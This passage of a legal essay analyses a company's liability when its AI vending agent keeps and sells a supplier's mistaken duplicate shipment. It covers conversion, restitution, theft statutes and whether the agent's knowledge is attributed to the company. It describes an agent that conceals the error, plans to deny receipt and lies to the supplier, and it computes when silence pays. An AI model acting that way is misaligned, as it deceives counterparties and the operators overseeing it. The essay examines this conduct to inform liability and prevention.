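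That explanation is less convincing if the buyer knows that the seller made a mistake, since a buyer generally cannot accept an offer that it knows the other side did not mean to make. Under the Code, if the buyer's act was wrongful towards the seller, it counts as acceptance only if the seller ratifies it. The supplier can therefore choose to treat the bottles as sold and claim the price, or to treat the sale to customers as a wrong and sue for conversion.

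### Conversion without bad faith

To win a conversion claim in California, the supplier must show that it owned the bottles or had a right to possess them, that the company dealt with them in a way inconsistent with that right, and that the supplier suffered damage. It does not have to show that anyone behaved badly. The Ninth Circuit confirmed this in *Serenity Inv., LLC v. SHK Strategic Capital, Ltd* (2026), a dispute similar to the duplicate shipment but over shares.

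An investment company, SHK, agreed to buy 101,640 shares in the finance company SoFi for about $1.64 million, then put the purchase on hold. The sellers' law firm transferred the shares anyway. SHK reported the mistake, and SoFi promised to reverse the transfer but never did. In 2018 an appraiser told SHK that it held more shares than its records showed, but SHK did not resolve the discrepancy. In 2021 SHK declared under penalty of perjury that it owned the shares.

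The sellers noticed about four years after the transfer. SHK offered them the original price, although the shares were by then worth about $4.19 million. It later returned the shares and settled the sellers' claims.

SHK then tried to recover part of its loss from the sellers' law firm and broker, whose carelessness had contributed to it. California allows this for strict liability torts but not for intentional ones, and the Ninth Circuit concluded that conversion is a strict liability tort. The defendant must have intended the act that deprived the owner of the goods, but the owner need not prove "bad faith, knowledge, or even negligence".

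Vendings and Stuff set up its machine to sell whatever was in it, and the machine sold the supplier's bottles. A court could find the necessary intention in that human decision without asking what the AI agent intended. The company would be liable even if the agent had never noticed the duplicate shipment.

An older case shows that an honest mistake helps little. In the Massachusetts Appellate Division's *Samuel N. Freedman, d/b/a Pioneer Supply Co. v. Superior Home Supply Corp* (1950), a haulage firm delivered 100 pressure cookers to the wrong retailer. The retailer had ordered 250 of the same cookers from the same manufacturer, so it assumed these were the first 100, sold them, and paid the manufacturer for them. The trial judge found no conversion because the retailer had acted in good faith, but the appeal judges held that this was an error and ordered a new trial.

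Good faith can still matter in borderline cases. The Restatement (Second) of Torts' *What Constitutes Conversion* (1965) lists it among the factors that decide whether an interference is serious enough to count as conversion. A diner who leaves a restaurant with someone else's hat by mistake and returns it at once has not converted it, but one who takes the hat to steal it has, even if he sees a policeman and puts it back immediately. Once customers have drunk the bottles, the supplier cannot recover them, so the interference is serious regardless of good faith.

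The ruling in *Serenity* could also help a deployer. If a software vendor carelessly built the agent so that it never compared deliveries with invoices, and that carelessness made the vendor liable to the supplier too, the deployer could ask the vendor to bear part of the damages. A jury would divide the loss according to fault, and proof that the agent had noticed the mistake might increase the deployer's share. A claim over 200 bottles would be too small to litigate, but the operator of several thousand machines might have one large enough to pursue.

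### Who owned the extra bottles

The company's best defence to conversion is that it owned the bottles. Under the Code, ownership normally passes to the buyer on delivery and returns to the seller if the buyer rejects the goods. The supplier would reply that it never meant to sell a second batch, so they were not part of any sale. The same dispute can arise in English law, and *The Proprietary Consequences of an Excess Delivery* (Lloyd's Maritime and Commercial Law Quarterly) examines when the buyer comes to own some or all of the goods.

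The defence would help the company little in the basic case, because if it owned the bottles, it bought them and owes $300. Ownership matters if the supplier wants more than the price, or if a prosecutor has to prove that the bottles belonged to someone else.

### When the supplier must first ask for the goods

A company does nothing wrong by taking in goods it receives through someone else's mistake. In New York, if a person obtained goods lawfully, keeping them becomes conversion only when the owner demands them back and the holder refuses. The Second Circuit explained in *Thyroff v. Nationwide Mutual Insurance Company* (2010) that requiring a demand gives the holder a chance to learn of the owner's claim and return the goods. In that case, an insurance agent lost his personal files when the insurer took back a leased computer. He told an employee that he had "lots of personal info" on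 it and wanted it back, but the court considered this too vague to be a demand.

A supplier should therefore identify the order and ask for the 200 extra bottles. It does not need to ask if the company has already sold them, because disposing of the goods before any demand is itself conversion. A demand is also unnecessary if it would be futile, according to a ruling discussed in the New York case *McGough v Leslie*. An agent's written plan to deny having received the duplicate would be good evidence of futility.

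If Mythos Preview had only left the goods in storage, a real supplier in New York might have had no conversion claim until it asked for them back. The supplier could still have claimed the price once the reasonable time for rejecting them had passed.

### Three hundred dollars or five hundred

The supplier could also claim restitution, either because it delivered the bottles by mistake or as an alternative to damages for conversion. In *Lehmann v. Schmidt* (1890), a dispute over wine, the California Supreme Court said that an owner may "waive the tort" and sue for the value of the goods.

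An innocent recipient would normally owe the value of the bottles, $300. A court could reduce the claim if, for example, the agent reasonably took the duplicate for a promotional gift and the company gave away 100 bottles that it would never have paid for. Making the company pay for those bottles would leave it worse off than if the mistake had never happened. A company that knew of the mistake could not use this defence.

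The supplier may be able to recover the $500 if the company was a conscious wrongdoer. Laycock, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Brief of Remedies and Restitution Scholars*, explain that damages depend on the plaintiff's loss, while disgorgement strips a wrongdoer of its profit. In one of their examples, *Olwell v. Nye & Nissen Co* (1946), a company used another man's egg-washing machine for over three years while he believed it was in storage. He had no use for the machine and it was not damaged, but the Washington Supreme Court still made the company pay for what it had gained.

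The scholars submitted their brief in *Sripetch v. SEC*, a securities case that the US Supreme Court decided in June 2026. *Supreme Court Rejects Investor Loss Requirement for SEC Disgorgement* (Cadigan, Shah and Skey, 2026) reports that the Court unanimously agreed that traditional equitable principles do not require proof of financial loss. The decision supports the supplier's argument that $300 is not an upper limit, though it does not bind a state court hearing a claim about bottles.

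The company could object to paying the full $500 because disgorgement covers only net profits, a limit that Mondaq traces to the Supreme Court's 2020 decision in *Liu v. SEC*. If card fees came to 10 cents a bottle, the company could deduct $20. The daily fee for its location would be harder to deduct because the company would have paid it anyway.

The other objection is that keeping the duplicate did not cause all of the company's gain. The company might have bought 200 more bottles elsewhere at $1.50 and sold them just as easily, in which case keeping the duplicate saved it only $300, and the remaining $200 came from its own machine and location. This is reasonable, but accepting it would leave a company that knowingly kept the goods no worse off than one that had paid for them. A court that wants to remove the profit from deliberate wrongdoing has good reason to reject the objection.

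| Claim | Likely amount | Does it matter whether the company knew? |
|---|---|---|
| Price of accepted goods | $300 | No |
| Conversion | $300 if the market price is still $1.50, plus interest | Not for ordinary damages |
| Restitution from an innocent recipient | $300 or less | Yes, knowledge removes the defence that could reduce it |
| Restitution from a conscious wrongdoer | Up to $500, less the costs of selling | Yes |

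The supplier can recover only one of these amounts. Whether it claims the contract price or damages for conversion matters if the market has moved, because conversion damages depend on the value of the goods at the time and place of the wrong. If a heatwave had raised the wholesale price to $2, the supplier could claim $400 for conversion. If the price had fallen to $1.20, it could claim only $240 for conversion and would do better to claim the contract price.

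### Why the bottles are not a gift

In the United States, a federal statute lets the recipient of unordered merchandise sent by post treat it as a gift. The statute refers to a "recipient", not a consumer, so Vendings and Stuff could try to rely on it, but it would probably fail. Congress was targeting sellers who sent people things they had not asked for and then demanded payment, not suppliers that accidentally fill a genuine order twice. Wholesalers also often deliver drinks by van rather than by post. California's statute covers the "voluntary and unsolicited" sending of goods as part of an offer to sell them, which does not describe a packing error.

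In Europe the answer is simpler, because EU and UK rules on unsolicited goods protect only consumers. German law lets a business reclaim goods even from a consumer if it sent them in the mistaken belief that the consumer had ordered them, and the consumer recognised the mistake or should have. A company that runs vending machines is unlikely to be treated better than that consumer.

### Theft by keeping quiet

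The Model Penal Code, on which many states based their criminal law, has an offence that fits these facts closely. Pennsylvania adopted it in its Crimes Code as *Theft of Property Lost, Mislaid or Delivered by Mistake*. A person commits theft if they obtain another's property, know that it was delivered under a mistake about its "nature or amount", and fail to take reasonable measures to return it, intending to deprive the owner of it. A duplicate shipment involves a mistake about the amount.

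A comment in the Guam Code Annotated's *Theft of Property Lost, Mislaid or Delivered by Mistake*, which has the same wording, says that the offence requires actual knowledge, so carelessness is not enough. Alaska's statute, *Theft of lost or mislaid property*, counts simply notifying the owner as a reasonable measure, so the email that would have rejected the surplus would also have been a good defence to theft.

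States differ on the details. Under the Utah Code's *Theft of lost, mislaid, or mistakenly delivered property* (2025), the purpose to deprive the owner can arise after delivery, so it would cover an agent that discovers the mistake a week later while checking its stock. The New Jersey Revised Statutes' *Theft of property lost, mislaid, or delivered by mistake* (2014) requires the defendant to know who the owner is and to convert the goods to their own use. An agent that has the supplier's email address and sells the bottles would meet both New Jersey conditions if it were a person.

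California, where the simulated business operates, did not adopt this section of the Model Penal Code. Prosecutors there might have to use the older law of larceny, under which a recipient is generally guilty only if they knew of the mistake and intended to keep the goods when they took them. The outcome of a case could therefore depend on when the agent first compared the delivery with the invoice.

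In England and Wales, theft under the Theft Act 1968 requires a dishonest appropriation of property belonging to another, with the intention of permanently depriving the other person of it. If a person receives property by another's mistake and has a duty to restore it, section 5(4) treats it as still belonging to the other. In *Attorney General's Reference (No 1 of 1983)*, a police force overpaid an officer by £74.74, and the Court of Appeal held that knowingly keeping such a payment could be theft.

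The manager of Vendings and Stuff did not know about the bottles, so he or she committed no theft under any of these laws. To convict the company, a prosecutor would have to attribute the software's knowledge and purpose to the company. Prosecutors face the same obstacle in criminal price-fixing cases. English law lets courts attribute certain economic crimes by a senior manager to the company, but the statute defines a senior manager as an individual, which excludes software.

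### Whether the company knew what its AI agent knew

The supplier can recover its $300 without proving knowledge, so most disputes would never reach the question of knowledge. It would matter to a supplier that wanted the $500 or punitive damages. The test in *Quoine*, which depends on the programmer's state of mind, would not help, because nobody who built the agent had thought about this delivery.

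Agency law normally treats a company as knowing what its employees learn in their work. If a human stock clerk had noticed the duplicate and decided to keep it, a court could easily treat the company as a conscious wrongdoer. The AI agent did the clerk's job, but it is not legally an agent, and treating it as the company's tool would not show that the company knew what the tool had recorded.

The Uniform Commercial Code treats an organisation as knowing a fact from the time the fact would have reached the individual conducting the transaction if the organisation had exercised due diligence, which means having reasonable routines for passing on important information. The agent's records showed 400 bottles received and 200 billed, and the manager would have learned this from a weekly alert. A court could therefore find that the company knew about the unbilled bottles without deciding whether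 software can know anything.

That rule applies to transactions under the Code, and a judge might not extend it to a claim for profits. The American Law Institute's 2011 restatement of restitution law reserves the harsher measure for defendants who know of the wrong or act despite a known risk of violating someone's rights. That might include a manager who had read that similar agents keep duplicate shipments and still gave an agent control of the stock without any checks, but it would not clearly include one who only failed to set up an alert.

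Other people may also have seen the bottles. Andon Labs sometimes helps its real AI-run vending machines with physical tasks such as restocking, for a fee. A person who carries 400 bottles into a storeroom knows how many arrived, but probably not how many the supplier billed. A court would then have to combine that person's knowledge with the agent's, and the person's knowledge alone would not show dishonesty.

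This difficulty did not arise in *Serenity*, because employees and an appraiser had told SHK about the extra shares. A deployer can be in the same position if its accountant finds 200 bottles that nobody paid for. If the manager then leaves the debt unpaid, a human at the company knows about it, so the supplier no longer needs the agent's reasoning to show that the company knew.

### Suppliers that never notice

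A supplier that doesn't discover the mistake won't sue. It may find at its next stock count that 200 bottles are missing and blame breakage or theft. The best evidence of what happened is in the customer's records, which the supplier normally cannot see unless it already has a reason to sue.

The ordinary remedies do little to deter an agent that only maximizes profit. If it tells the supplier about the mistake, pays $300 for the extra bottles and sells them, it makes $200. If it keeps quiet and the supplier never notices, it makes $500. If the supplier notices and recovers the price, the agent still makes $200. Keeping quiet never leaves it worse off, apart from legal costs and the risk of losing the supplier.

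Disgorgement removes the financial advantage of keeping quiet only if suppliers notice often enough. Let p be the chance that the supplier discovers the mistake and recovers the full $500. Keeping quiet is then worth $500 × (1 − p) on average, compared with $200 for paying. The two are equal when p is 0.6, so dishonesty is more profitable than paying unless suppliers catch at least three in five duplicates.

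Limitation periods also protect the company, because they can expire before the supplier learns what happened. A seller generally has four years to sue for the price under the Code, and California allows three years for conversion, although deliberate concealment may extend these periods. If the supplier asks whether a second delivery arrived and the agent says no, the company loses some of this protection and may also face a fraud claim.

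A deployer can prevent most of this with ordinary accounting software that compares each order with the delivery note and the invoice. Businesses already use such checks to avoid paying for goods that never arrived. The same comparison reveals goods that arrived without a bill, if the deployer sets the software to report mistakes in the deployer's favour to a person.
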